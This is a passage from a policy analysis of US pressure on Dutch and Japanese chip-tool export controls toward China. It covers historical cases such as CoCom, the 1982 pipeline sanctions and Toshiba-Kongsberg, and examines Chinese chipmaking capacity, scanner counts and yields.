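If b is 5 and c is 4, the net cost of giving in falls from €12 billion to €3 billion, and a 7.5 per cent chance of a cut-off is enough to make the ally give in. If b and c together exceed 12, the ally will act without any threat. Outsiders see only whether the ally acted, and many combinations of these numbers could lead to the same decision.

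The ally must also believe that complying will end the threat. If it expects to face the same penalty over a later demand with probability q, complying reduces its risk only from p to q. If p is 50 per cent and q is 25 per cent, complying avoids an expected loss of €10 billion but costs €12 billion. The Dutch have some reason to expect new demands, because BIS claimed jurisdiction over ASML's older immersion machines less than two months after the Dutch controls on newer ones took effect.

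A common deadline could help governments that already want to act. The Center for a New American Security in Washington (CNAS 2026) points out that no country wants to be the first to cut itself off from the Chinese market. If every ally faces the same deadline, each knows that the others are moving too. This could matter more for retaliation than for lost sales, because China would find it harder to single out one government. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly sell different machines, so they rarely compete for the same sales.

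### A threat too costly to carry out

The Dutch government has good reason to think BIS is unlikely to stop every American part from reaching ASML. TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea, and Intel and Micron in the United States all depend on ASML's machines. Under a full cut-off, these companies would first lose the new machines they had ordered. Then, as light sources and other parts wore out, their existing machines would start to fail. TSMC makes Nvidia's AI processors, so a penalty meant to protect the American lead in AI would disrupt the supply of the chips on which that lead depends.

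A threat is more believable when the country making it would lose little by carrying it out. *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of foreign aid and sanctions, argues that countries take threats from their aid donors more seriously because a donor saves money by cutting aid. The US government has no such payment to withhold from ASML.

The MATCH Act would solve only part of this problem, because BIS would still decide how severely to punish a violation. ChinaTalk expects the administration to stay close to the status quo and enforce little beyond the minimum.

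Fines would do much less damage to other chipmakers. The table compares three penalties with the illustrative €12 billion cost of giving in. It assumes that ASML keeps selling China about €8 billion of machines a year and that BIS fines it for one year's sales.

| Penalty | ASML's loss | Chance needed for the ally to comply | Harm to other chipmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cut-off for a year | €40 billion | 30% | Very high |
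| Maximum fine, twice the value of the sales | €16 billion | 75% | Low |
| Fine at the rate Seagate paid, about 27% of sales | €2.2 billion | Not enough even if certain | Low |

ASML could not ignore a fine, because it has factories and other property in California and Connecticut. But the maximum fine would be more than fifty times what Seagate paid, and the Dutch would probably doubt that BIS would impose one that large.

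A more credible measure, which the MATCH Act would also allow, is to withhold American parts such as Cymer's light sources only from machines bound for China. Intel and TSMC would still get their machines, so Washington could keep the ban for years. ASML would lose many of its Chinese sales whatever the Dutch government decided, so the government would gain little by refusing to cooperate. But ASML could buy immersion light sources from Gigaphoton instead, so Washington would need Japan's help to make the ban effective.

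Prosecutors could also charge individual executives, who would then have to avoid travelling to the United States. The president could raise tariffs on Dutch goods other than lithography machines, though that would make a joint European response more likely.

### Forty-five years of CoCom

The longest-running attempt at agreed controls was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, which restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter in a 1979 study for Congress, traces it to talks between the United States, Britain and France. Most other NATO countries and Japan joined. CoCom had no treaty. Its members met in Paris, agreed on lists of goods and applied them through their own laws. Decisions had to be unanimous, and a member needed an exception from the others to sell a listed item.

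American pressure, American aid and fear of the Soviet Union all helped to create CoCom, the Cold War committee that coordinated Western export controls. Bown (2023) notes that the European members depended on American aid in the early years, and links this to American influence over the first control lists. A 1951 American law also threatened to end aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc, though no president used it to cut off an ally.

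CoCom worked best when Washington asked for less. *Economic Containment*, Mastanduno's history of the committee, found that it functioned reasonably well in the 1960s, after the members had settled on a narrow list of militarily important goods. In the 1970s relations with Moscow improved, and members, including the United States, requested thousands of exceptions a year. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) describes how the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped it improve its missile guidance.

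It is hard to say how much the controls achieved. In 1978 the Pentagon official in charge of export controls estimated that they had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The Defense Department later calculated that Soviet spying and smuggling had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile. The Soviet economy was also bad at using the technology it did obtain.

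Lind and Mastanduno think the United States will find agreement harder now than it did under CoCom. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of any CoCom member's total, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. They advise against a new CoCom because a formal organisation would force governments to choose openly between Washington and Beijing. Their warning applies less to a small group that covers only chip tools, since the Netherlands and Japan already restrict those.

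### The pipeline sanctions of 1982

In December 1981, after Poland's communist government declared martial law, President Reagan banned American companies from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. In June 1982 he extended the ban to equipment that foreign companies made under American licences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Soviet Pipeline* (1982), a briefing by the research arm of Congress. The extended ban also covered the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

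European governments stood to lose large orders, and they also wanted the gas. The Congressional Research Service reported in another briefing that orders for this and other Soviet pipelines might reach $10 billion to $15 billion in the first half of the decade, enough to make the difference between prosperity and recession for some industries. *Gas Pipeline* (1982), the European Community's formal protest, argued that Soviet gas would reduce the Community's reliance on other foreign suppliers and would never provide as much as 4 per cent of its energy.

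Britain invoked its Protection of Trading Interests Act against the American rules in July. The minister, Peter Rees, told parliament that the order was not intended to release British companies from their contracts (Hansard, 1982). In August the French government ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to keep making and shipping compressors. Washington barred the subsidiary and another French company, Creusot-Loire, from receiving American goods and technology, but prepared narrower penalties for the British company John Brown. *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, praised the response to France as tough and responsible.

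Opposition also grew in Congress, where the House of Representatives prepared to vote on overturning the policy (The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Soviet Pipeline Vote*). On 12 November Reagan wrote to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that he was lifting the sanctions (*Reagan letter to Thatcher*, 1982). He announced the decision the next day, less than five months after he had extended the ban, and said the allies had agreed on a plan for trade with the Soviet bloc. President Mitterrand denied that France had any part in such an accord (NZPA-Reuter's *France remains apart from gasline accord*).

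The Europeans had a lot to lose by giving in, and they doubted that Washington would persist. Thatcher also resented that the United States was still selling wheat to the Soviet Union, much as Dutch ministers now resent American sales of AI chips to China. French and British companies already had equipment ready to ship, so new American penalties could not stop those deliveries.

ASML is more exposed, because it needs American parts for every machine it builds. ChinaTalk adds that Reagan acted with little consultation, while the MATCH Act follows years of talks. It also notes that European governments considered the pipeline vital to their energy security. These are good reasons to expect less defiance now. But the pipeline case shows that allied governments can order companies to disobey Washington, and that Washington may back down first. The Center on Global Energy Policy (2019), at Columbia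 University, suggests that transatlantic harmony over sanctions may be the exception.

### Toshiba, Kongsberg and the quiet propellers

Pressure worked better five years later. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, had sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment whose export CoCom prohibited. A Leningrad shipyard used it to make quieter submarine propellers, which left NATO struggling to track the submarines. According to Lind and Mastanduno, Toshiba had turned down Soviet buyers before but reconsidered when it learned that French companies were selling similar machines.

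The affair became public in 1987 and caused an uproar in Congress. Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and hired more licensing staff. A Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its employees. Norway adopted a new export control law that December. In 1988 Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years and barred their parent companies from US government contracts, with exceptions for goods that American buyers could not easily replace.

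In this case, the incentives favoured compliance. The Soviet contract was worth about $17 million, while Toshiba sold billions of dollars' worth of goods in the United States. Congress could punish the companies without closing American factories. Japan and Norway also had reason to fear Soviet submarines, which had bases near both countries. Most importantly, both governments had already accepted the rule that Washington was asking them to enforce. However, the pressure succeeded only after the Soviet Union had obtained the machines.

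### Why allies give in

In *The Sanctions Paradox*, Drezner (1999) argues that governments seldom use economic coercion against allies but can win large concessions when they do. Allies expect fewer future disputes than adversaries do, so they worry less that giving in now will weaken them later and can concentrate on the immediate losses. In one of Drezner's examples, the United States refused in 1991 to guarantee $10 billion in loans to Israel unless it stopped building new settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir rejected the condition and lost the next election, and his successor agreed to a freeze.

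The theory also holds that a threat is worth making only if the target would lose much more than the country making it. A full cut-off of ASML fails this test because it would also badly hurt the United States, but a ban on parts for scanners bound for China might pass. The political side of the theory is less encouraging for the United States, because after American tariffs, threats over Greenland and repeated demands about ASML, the Dutch may expect enough future disputes to bargain more like an adversary.

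*The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner, 2003) argues that most successful coercion succeeds at the threat stage, before anyone imposes sanctions. Famous cases such as the pipeline are therefore a biased sample, because threats that worked left fewer traces. For the same reason, the absence of American penalties against ASML does not prove that threats played no part.

### What moved The Hague and Tokyo

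The Dutch have mostly agreed to requests that cost them little. ASML expected neither the 2023 nor the 2024 controls to affect its finances much. Neither ally has accepted a ban on servicing, which ASML says could cost it up to 15 per cent of its revenue. When M is close to zero, a weak threat, a mild concern or a small favour may be enough to secure agreement. The Dutch decisions to agree are therefore poor evidence that a threat could win an expensive concession.

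The allied controls of 2023 and 2025 followed American ones within months, which suggests American influence. But intelligence briefings and polite requests could have led to the same timing as threats. A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed to limit exports only "under significant duress". This is the most direct evidence of coercion, though an official from the government applying the pressure may overrate its effect. The published accounts describe no explicit threat to use the FDPR against allied toolmakers before the January 2023 understanding.

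The threat of July 2024 may have hastened measures the allies could accept, such as longer control lists, but it did not get them to ban servicing, the main American demand.

The 2024 exemptions explain the later decisions better than the earlier ones, because the United States is not known to have given anything in return for the Dutch decision on EUV in 2019 or the 2023 understanding. The exemptions are also hard to distinguish from threats, because Washington was offering relief from a burden it had created and could restore.

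South Korea could have won relief from some American licence requirements by adopting equivalent controls, but according to Lind and Mastanduno it had enacted no export control laws of its own against China by 2025. This suggests that American pressure and a possible exemption do not always persuade an ally to adopt controls. But South Korea depends more on Chinese trade than the Netherlands does and faces greater security threats in its region, so comparing the two countries cannot isolate the motive.

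Official statements offer little evidence of why the two governments adopted controls. Both cite security, but they would probably do so even if they had yielded to threats, to avoid looking weak at home or provoking China. The Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing on 25 November 2026 that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions (People's Daily Online), but his hosts also wanted to hear this.

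The Dutch probably restricted upgrades and older immersion machines more tightly than they needed to satisfy Washington, though this may be partly because Dutch law favours rules that name no country.

The allies kept their controls when the American government became less active, which is the best evidence that their concern was genuine. The Trump administration made no major additions to the tool controls in 2025, yet both the EU and Japan added controls that autumn. Some pressure remained, however. American officials were still asking both governments to restrict maintenance early that year, and the allies knew they could lose their exemption.

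No one can observe what the Netherlands and Japan would have done in 2023 without American pressure. Cabinet papers and dated records of licence refusals would help but might not settle the question, because American intelligence may have created some of the concern that the two governments acted on. Most plausibly, Washington influenced the timing and the choice of tools, and the allies' own concern helps explain why the controls have stayed in place.

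### Enforcement after agreement and after compulsion

Foreign courts and officials helped Washington in the Toshiba case because the rule had been agreed, whereas Washington's use of compulsion in the pipeline dispute turned foreign governments against it. Yet agreed rules can be badly enforced. France defended its milling-machine sale partly by arguing that CoCom did not work very well, and Japanese officials had missed Toshiba's violation for years. A National Academies panel of American experts still considered the multilateral system essential to keeping strategic technology from the Soviet Union, and described some unilateral American controls as major irritants to the allies.

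Companies may obey Washington even when their governments object, as Total did when it left Iran. ASML and Tokyo Electron would probably do the same. A machine the size of a bus is hard to sell in secret, but compulsion would work less well for spare parts and repairs.

For example, an agreed control that covers 60 per cent of the sales that worry US officials, and stops 90 per cent of those it covers, would block 54 per cent overall. An imposed control that covers 95 per cent and stops 70 per cent of those would block about 67 per cent. If resentful allied officials stopped helping and the success rate fell to 50 per cent, the imposed control would block only about 48 per cent. New lithography machines probably resemble the imposed control with the 70 per cent success rate, and parts and repairs the one with 50 per cent.

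Controls that allies agree to tend to last longer than those Washington imposes. An imposed control lasts only while Washington is willing to enforce it. When Reagan lifted the pipeline ban, European law contained no matching embargo. Norway's export control law, adopted after the Kongsberg affair, is still in force more than thirty years after CoCom's members dissolved the committee.

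## What the restrictions have done to Chinese chipmaking

Pressing allies to match American controls makes sense only if it changes what Chinese factories can produce. China spent far more on foreign chip tools in 2024 than in 2022, but it still makes few advanced chips, and they are expensive to produce.

### Record purchases of foreign tools

The best sales figures are in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee wants much tighter controls, but congressional staff obtained the data from the toolmakers themselves. Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam and Tokyo Electron supply 80 to 85 per cent of the world market. Chinese customers paid them $38 billion in fiscal 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022 and 39 per cent of their total revenue.

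Chinese customs data are less useful, because they record the country a machine left and not the nationality of its maker.

| Shipped from | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $14.3 billion | $6.4 billion (first half) |
| Singapore | about $4.9 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Malaysia | less than $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion |
| United States | about $3 billion | about $2 billion |

The Japanese figures come from TrendForce's *China’s 1H25 Chip Equipment Imports From Japan Dip 2.9%* (2025), which puts China's total tool imports in 2024 at $47.1 billion. The other figures come from a Nikkei Asia analysis in KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. Their 2024 values are calculated from the growth rates in that analysis.

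Direct American shipments to China fell by a third, but American companies also build machines in Singapore and Malaysia. The three largest earned nearly $19 billion in China in fiscal 2025, according to TrendForce, more than nine times the value of shipments that customs recorded from the United States. Customs totals also depend on which machines an analyst counts. Nikkei's figure for Japan, a little over $42 billion for 2020 to 2025, is hard to reconcile with the $14.3 billion for 2024 alone.

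### Buying ahead of the Dutch rules

China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 24 per cent in the second quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third, when the first Dutch controls on immersion machines took effect, according to *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025 (Updated)* (Tom's Hardware, 2023).

Stockpiling explains only part of this. Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said Chinese customers had placed most of the orders in 2022, when ASML could fill fewer than half of them. Other customers had since postponed deliveries, which freed machines for China. But some of the 2022 orders may also have been a precaution, because Washington was already pressing the Dutch.

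China kept buying chipmaking tools after the rules took effect. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated how many of the lithography machines ASML sold each year went to China.

| China's share of machines sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry lithography (older types) | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

Chinese orders for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i fell to zero in 2024 because of the Dutch controls, while orders for the less accurate NXT:1980i nearly tripled. The Dutch rule therefore lowered the quality of the scanners China could buy but not their number. The Dutch government did not require licences for the older model until September 2024, which gave Chinese factories a year to order it.

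China imported $11.1 billion of Japanese tools in 2023, according to RELAYTO's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, and 29 per cent more in 2024, the first full year under Japan's rules. These annual figures do not show a rush of purchases followed by a slump. Either the 23 kinds of tool Japan listed made up little of the trade, or the Japanese government licensed most of it.

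Foreign toolmakers have since become less dependent on Chinese customers. China accounted for about 16 per cent of ASML's total sales in the first half of 2026, below the company's full-year forecast of 20 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). Tokyo Electron earned more than 40 per cent of its fiscal 2025 revenue in China and expected about 35 per cent the year after (Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*).

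### How much of the trade is backfill

The committee's data also show that between 2022 and 2024 the three American toolmakers' sales to Chinese companies already under American restrictions at the time of sale fell by 56 per cent, to $786 million. Sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

Most of ASML's sales were not backfill, because no American company makes competing scanners, but Tokyo Electron's could be. The decline in American companies' sales works out to about $1 billion. If Tokyo Electron's sales tripled, they rose by about $0.8 billion, enough to replace most of that loss. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, so backfill in these products was probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, a small part of the $38 billion.

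American rules also let many sales through. Lam's sales to companies already under restriction fell by $900 million between 2023 and 2024. But its sales to all the companies that Washington had restricted by February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion, because Lam found new customers that Washington had not yet listed. BIS also licensed many sales to SMIC. It approved 110 of the 196 licences that one toolmaker applied for between 2021 and 2024, and refused 22. These were probably for less advanced tools, but allied governments can fairly ask why they should refuse sales more often than Washington did.

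### SMIC's best process

SMIC's most advanced process, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined cross-sections of the Kirin 9030 and of a phone chip made on N6, a TSMC process from 2020, under an electron microscope.

SMIC has clearly caught up with TSMC's N6 process in transistor density. It fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 108 million for N6, though the small difference means little because the measurements come from a handful of cuts. SMIC's chips are harder to make because their finest wires are 32.5 nanometres apart, which requires quadruple patterning, while the N6 wires need only double patterning.

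Huawei's own phone processors are a better measure of the damage. In 2020 TSMC was making them on its N5 process, which fits about 138 million transistors into a square millimetre. Five years after the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC, Huawei's newest phone processor was made on SMIC's N+3 process, which is nearly a fifth less dense than N5. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, based on a separate teardown, also places N+3 well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

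AI processors are harder to make than phone chips because they are much larger. A simple model of yield, the share of chips that work, is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit of area. The Kirin 9030 measures about 1.4 square centimetres, and a large AI chip might measure 6.5. SMIC does not publish its defect rate. At 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 76 per cent of the phone chips would work but only 27 per cent of the AI chips. At 0.5 defects, the yields would be 50 and 4 per cent. Manufacturers can switch off faulty sections and sell the rest of a chip, so usable yields are higher than this.

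TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concludes for this reason that N+3 is not a viable process for data-centre processors. This is a commercial judgement, and a factory with enough state support can keep making chips at yields that would bankrupt TSMC.

### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of how many Ascend AI chips Huawei could make in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The House Select Committee on the CCP cites an American government assessment of no more than 200,000 and a press report of 250,000. Another analysis projected 800,000, because Huawei had a stockpile of high-bandwidth memory, and then about 300,000 in 2026 once the stockpile ran out. American companies were expected to deploy more than 14 million AI chips in the United States alone in 2025, many of them two to four times as powerful as Huawei's. Even the highest estimate for Huawei is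 less than 6 per cent of that number.

Recent announcements from China include little information about production volume. Huawei now plans to have its Ascend 960DT ready in early 2027, nine months ahead of schedule, according to Ma (2026), in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. SMIC reported record revenue of $3.19 billion for the third quarter of 2026 and credited demand for AI-related chips (Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). But the products it named, such as power-management and controller chips, mostly come from older production lines.

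The gap is smaller in memory chips. Ahmad and Wagner found chips from both CXMT and Samsung in versions of the same Huawei phone. CXMT's were about one generation behind Samsung's, which had been in volume production since 2022. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production of a newer generation. YMTC, on the Entity List since December 2022, was selling storage memory with about 270 layers by early 2025, more than twice the US threshold of 128 layers.

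High-bandwidth memory is the weak point in Chinese chipmaking, and several of the assessments that the House committee cites describe it as the main limit on Huawei's AI chip production. Manufacturers must thin DRAM chips, stack them and connect them vertically, and one bad chip can ruin a stack.

### Which shortage matters most

*Where China's AI chip supply chain stands in 2026*, a paper from the Central European research institute CEIAS, attributes China's shortage of both logic and memory chips to its lack of EUV and, to a large extent, immersion DUV machines. The explanation is persuasive for EUV and logic, because EUV would let SMIC print its finest layers in fewer steps, with better yields, and move on to denser processes. It explains less about memory, since Micron made DRAM comparable to Samsung's 2022 generation without EUV, and storage memory depends more on etching deep holes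 than on printing fine lines.

A shortage of immersion scanners is even less likely to explain the number of AI chips. Suppose a wafer holds 80 large chips, an AI processor uses two of them, as Huawei's Ascend 910C does, and each wafer passes through an immersion scanner 60 times. A scanner that handles 4,000 wafer passes a day can handle about 1.46 million a year. The table shows what 300,000 processors would require at the two yields calculated above.

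| Yield of large chips | Wafers a year | Scanners needed |
|---|---|---|
| 27% | about 28,000 | about 1 |
| 4% | about 190,000 | about 8 |

These figures are illustrative. A real factory needs spare machines, and the most critical layers need the most accurate ones. But even if the estimate is several times too low, China already has enough scanners for its current output of AI chips. Memory and yield limit that output more than scanners do. More scanners would matter if China solved those problems and wanted to make millions of processors a year, or if SMIC needed the same production lines for phone chips.

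### Counting the scanners

The claim that China has 1,400 ASML machines comes from a 2023 interview with Shen Bo, ASML's China manager. As Tom's Hardware noted, his figure included measurement and inspection systems as well as lithography machines, so it is a poor measure of how many scanners China has.

A better estimate uses ASML's annual reports, which list worldwide sales of 81 immersion machines in 2022, 125 in 2023 and 129 in 2024. Multiplying these figures by the House committee's percentages for China gives Chinese purchases of about 21, 56 and 90, or 167 over the three years. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* estimates about 180 DUV machines for 2021 to 2024, which is consistent with this count if it included only immersion models. Adding the machines China bought before 2022 and after 2024, a total of around 300 is plausible. Including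 dry lithography machines, China bought more than 500 machines from ASML from 2022 to 2024.

### How long they would run without ASML

*ASML's Blowout Quarter Is a Geopolitical Signal* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian research centre, argues that a servicing ban would matter more than a sales ban. The prediction that the machines would stop within a year without servicing comes from unnamed experts, and nobody has published failure data to support it.

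The best evidence comes from what happened after the American toolmakers Applied, Lam and KLA withdrew in October 2022. SMIC kept its lines running, brought out a 7-nanometre phone processor in 2023 and reached N+3 in 2025. Its etchers, deposition machines and inspection tools evidently still worked a year after losing their makers' support. However, Tokyo Electron and ASML stayed, and a wider ban would remove their help. Scanners are also more complicated than etchers, and no Chinese company yet offers an equivalent replacement for them.

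Chinese factories already use independent engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. They could also hire ASML's local staff or the subcontractors that already do some of the field work. ChinaTalk names Beijing RSLaser as a possible Chinese source of lasers for the scanners. Precision lenses and mirrors would be much harder to replace, because ASML gets them only from Zeiss. A factory could take them from another scanner, since China has about 300 immersion machines.

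The machines' performance would probably decline before they failed. A scanner that drifts by a nanometre still prints wafers, but fewer of the chips work, and quadruple patterning leaves the least room for such errors. Yields would fall first on N+3, while those for simple chips might hardly change.

If advanced factories had 60 suitable scanners and lost half of the remaining ones each year, they would have 30 after one year and seven or eight after three. By the earlier calculation, seven or eight would still be about enough to make 300,000 AI processors at the lower yield, if Beijing gave them priority over phones. But if the scanners lost accuracy and the yield of large chips fell from 4 to 1 per cent, the same output would need about 30 scanners and would become impossible after the first year. The effect on AI therefore depends more on the scanners' accuracy than on how many still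 work. A decline over two to four years seems more likely than a sudden stop, but the uncertainty is large in both directions.

The Dutch government may already have tested this on a small scale. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the government would let ASML's licences to maintain its best immersion machines in China expire at the end of the year. The government has not published its decision. ASML was still servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories in 2026, according to ChinaTalk, so any restriction was partial.

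### China's own tools

Chinese factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share passed 40 per cent in etching and deposition, but was 25 per cent in measurement and 18 per cent in lithography. Most of the Chinese lithography machines were for older chips or for packaging. CSIS estimates that Chinese lithography meets only about 1 per cent of the country's needs, which may be because it leaves such machines out.

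Naura, which makes etchers and deposition tools, rose from eighth place among the world's toolmakers in 2022 to fifth in 2025, and three Chinese companies are now in the top 20 (China Daily, *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20*, 2026). These sales rankings show commercial success in a protected market, but they don't show that the companies are technically equal to foreign rivals. In early 2026 several Chinese industry leaders, including the head of Naura, called their sector "small, fragmented and weak", according to TrendForce.

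The rule that factories must buy half their tools domestically applies only to new capacity and came too late to explain the rise to 35 per cent. An earlier official target of 30 per cent may have contributed to the rise.

China's first immersion scanners for commercial factories come from Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023. It has absorbed engineers from SMEE and from Yuliangsheng, a start-up linked to Huawei. Aishengna delivered five scanners in July 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), and plans about 20 for 2027. ASML sells about 130 immersion machines a year. Aishengna's machines are in factories for testing, and nobody has published their speed or accuracy. A Yuliangsheng prototype that SMIC began testing in 2025 drew comparisons with an ASML model from 2008.

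These scanners also depend on imports. Late deliveries of Japanese components have held production to about five this year. Chinese suppliers have less than 1 per cent of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use (James, *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, 2026). In November SMEE said that more than 90 per cent of the key components in its latest lithography systems were Chinese (DIGITIMES, *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing*, 2026). The remaining components could still stop production if they included the lenses.

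China's EUV project is further from producing chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine early that year, partly with parts from old ASML machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had made no working chips. The Chinese government wants it to produce chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The Straits Times reported in July 2026 that the project was still years from production. One Chinese research group has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, while ASML's production machines use about 600 watts.

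The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in June 2026 when Chinese DUV machines might support large-scale production. One method starts in 2002, when SMEE was founded, and adds the 30 years between the first DUV research tool in 1988 and TSMC's 7-nanometre production in 2018, which gives 2032. A later starting point gives 2038. The other method treats China's 2025 prototype as equal to ASML's 2007 machines and adds the 8 to 11 years that ASML and TSMC then needed, which gives 2033 to 2036. For EUV, the same methods give dates between 2037 and 2044.

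ASML's history is only one case, and China can copy technology that ASML had to invent. China also has former ASML employees, stolen designs, generous state funding and increasingly capable AI to help with software and simulation. But ASML could rely on suppliers such as Zeiss that were already the best in the world. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects fully Chinese DUV machines by 2030. Aishengna's deliveries do not settle the disagreement, because a few machines on trial are far from large-scale production at 7 nanometres.

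### What each control explains

The Dutch refusal to license EUV exports to China, which followed American persuasion, has probably held back Chinese logic chips more than any other restriction. The later Dutch controls on immersion machines did less, because China bought more scanners after the controls began.

American extraterritorial rules had their largest effects on finished chips. The 2020 Huawei rules ended TSMC's production for Huawei. The December 2024 rule stopped Samsung and SK Hynix from selling high-bandwidth memory to China, and this memory is now the most likely limit on production of Huawei's Ascend chips. Both rules forced suppliers in allied or friendly places to comply, and they worked quickly because Huawei had no comparable source at home.

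The effect of American controls on American tools is harder to isolate. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China's capacity for advanced logic has grown only slowly since the US added SMIC to the Entity List in 2020, and attributes this to American, Dutch and Japanese controls together. SMIC's difficulty in buying American inspection tools may have contributed to the slow growth, because low yields result partly from failing to find defects early. Tokyo Electron and Chinese suppliers lessened the effect of American controls on etching and deposition tools.

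Much of the growth of Chinese toolmaking would have happened without the American controls, since Beijing's plans predate them, as CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* also notes. Between 2019 and 2024 Chinese companies gained market share in six equipment categories, including testing and packaging tools, which foreign governments had barely restricted, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But growth sped up. The domestic share of Chinese tool purchases rose from 6 to 14 per cent between 2020 and 2023, by the House committee's figures, or less than 3 percentage points a year. The industry association's figures imply about 8 points a year from 2022 to 2025. The two series do not quite match, and state funding also grew, so the controls explain an unknown part of the acceleration. American controls probably explain more of it than allied ones, because the acceleration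 was strong in etching and deposition, where Lam and Applied had to withdraw.

Closing the gap in allied controls now would therefore have little effect on this year's output of AI chips, unless a servicing ban quickly ruined the accuracy of China's best scanners. It would do more to limit how far China can expand production once it has enough high-bandwidth memory. At the 2024 rate, China would add about 90 immersion scanners a year from ASML, while Aishengna hopes to build 20 in 2027. A ban on new immersion machines would constrain Chinese production into the 2030s if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, or for about four years if Patel is right.

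## Whether the method would work for other chokepoints

If the United States can make Dutch and Japanese toolmakers follow American rules, it could try the same with foreign suppliers of other sensitive goods. Since 2020 it has already applied the FDPR to chips for Huawei, electronics for Russia and the memory in AI processors, and in 2025 it briefly stopped sales of chip-design software to China. Synthetic DNA could be a candidate, because some suppliers still don't check whether orders contain dangerous sequences.

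### Who can use a chokepoint

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why a few governments have this power. Companies build global networks for efficiency, and the networks tend to concentrate. For example, a bank joins the messaging system that other banks use, which makes the system more attractive to the next bank. Eventually most traffic passes through a few hubs, and no bank can leave unless many others leave with it. A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the concept more broadly, as exploiting a position in such a network for bargaining advantage.

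To control a hub, a government needs both legal authority over it and domestic institutions that can use that authority. Farrell and Newman compare two networks to show this. The first is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks. The United States and Europe together had the authority and the institutions to control it, and Lawfare, a website on national security law, recounts that they made it cut off Iranian banks in 2012. The second is the internet. Washington could collect information from the American companies at its centre, but it had no institution that could order them to cut other countries off.

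The theory does not cover goods that many suppliers sell without shared infrastructure. It also treats a government's power to close its own market as a separate kind of leverage, which depends on having a large economy rather than a hub.

ASML is a hub in this sense, but it is a Dutch company. Washington has direct authority only over the American parts and technology that ASML uses, and it uses the FDPR to claim authority over the finished machine.

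### Six conditions

Chip tools have six features that make this claim easier to enforce:

- Few suppliers, such as ASML and Nikon for immersion scanners.
- An American input that suppliers cannot replace, such as the San Diego light sources in ASML's EUV machines.
- Home governments that depend on the United States for protection and customers, and so have reasons to settle a dispute.
- Items large enough to leave a trail of shipping and installation records.
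- Continuing dependence on parts and service, which a supplier can withdraw after a sale.
- A control that Washington already applies to its own companies.

Some of these features may be incidental. Each of the other cases lacks at least one, which gives some idea of how much the missing features matter.

### Huawei loses its foundry

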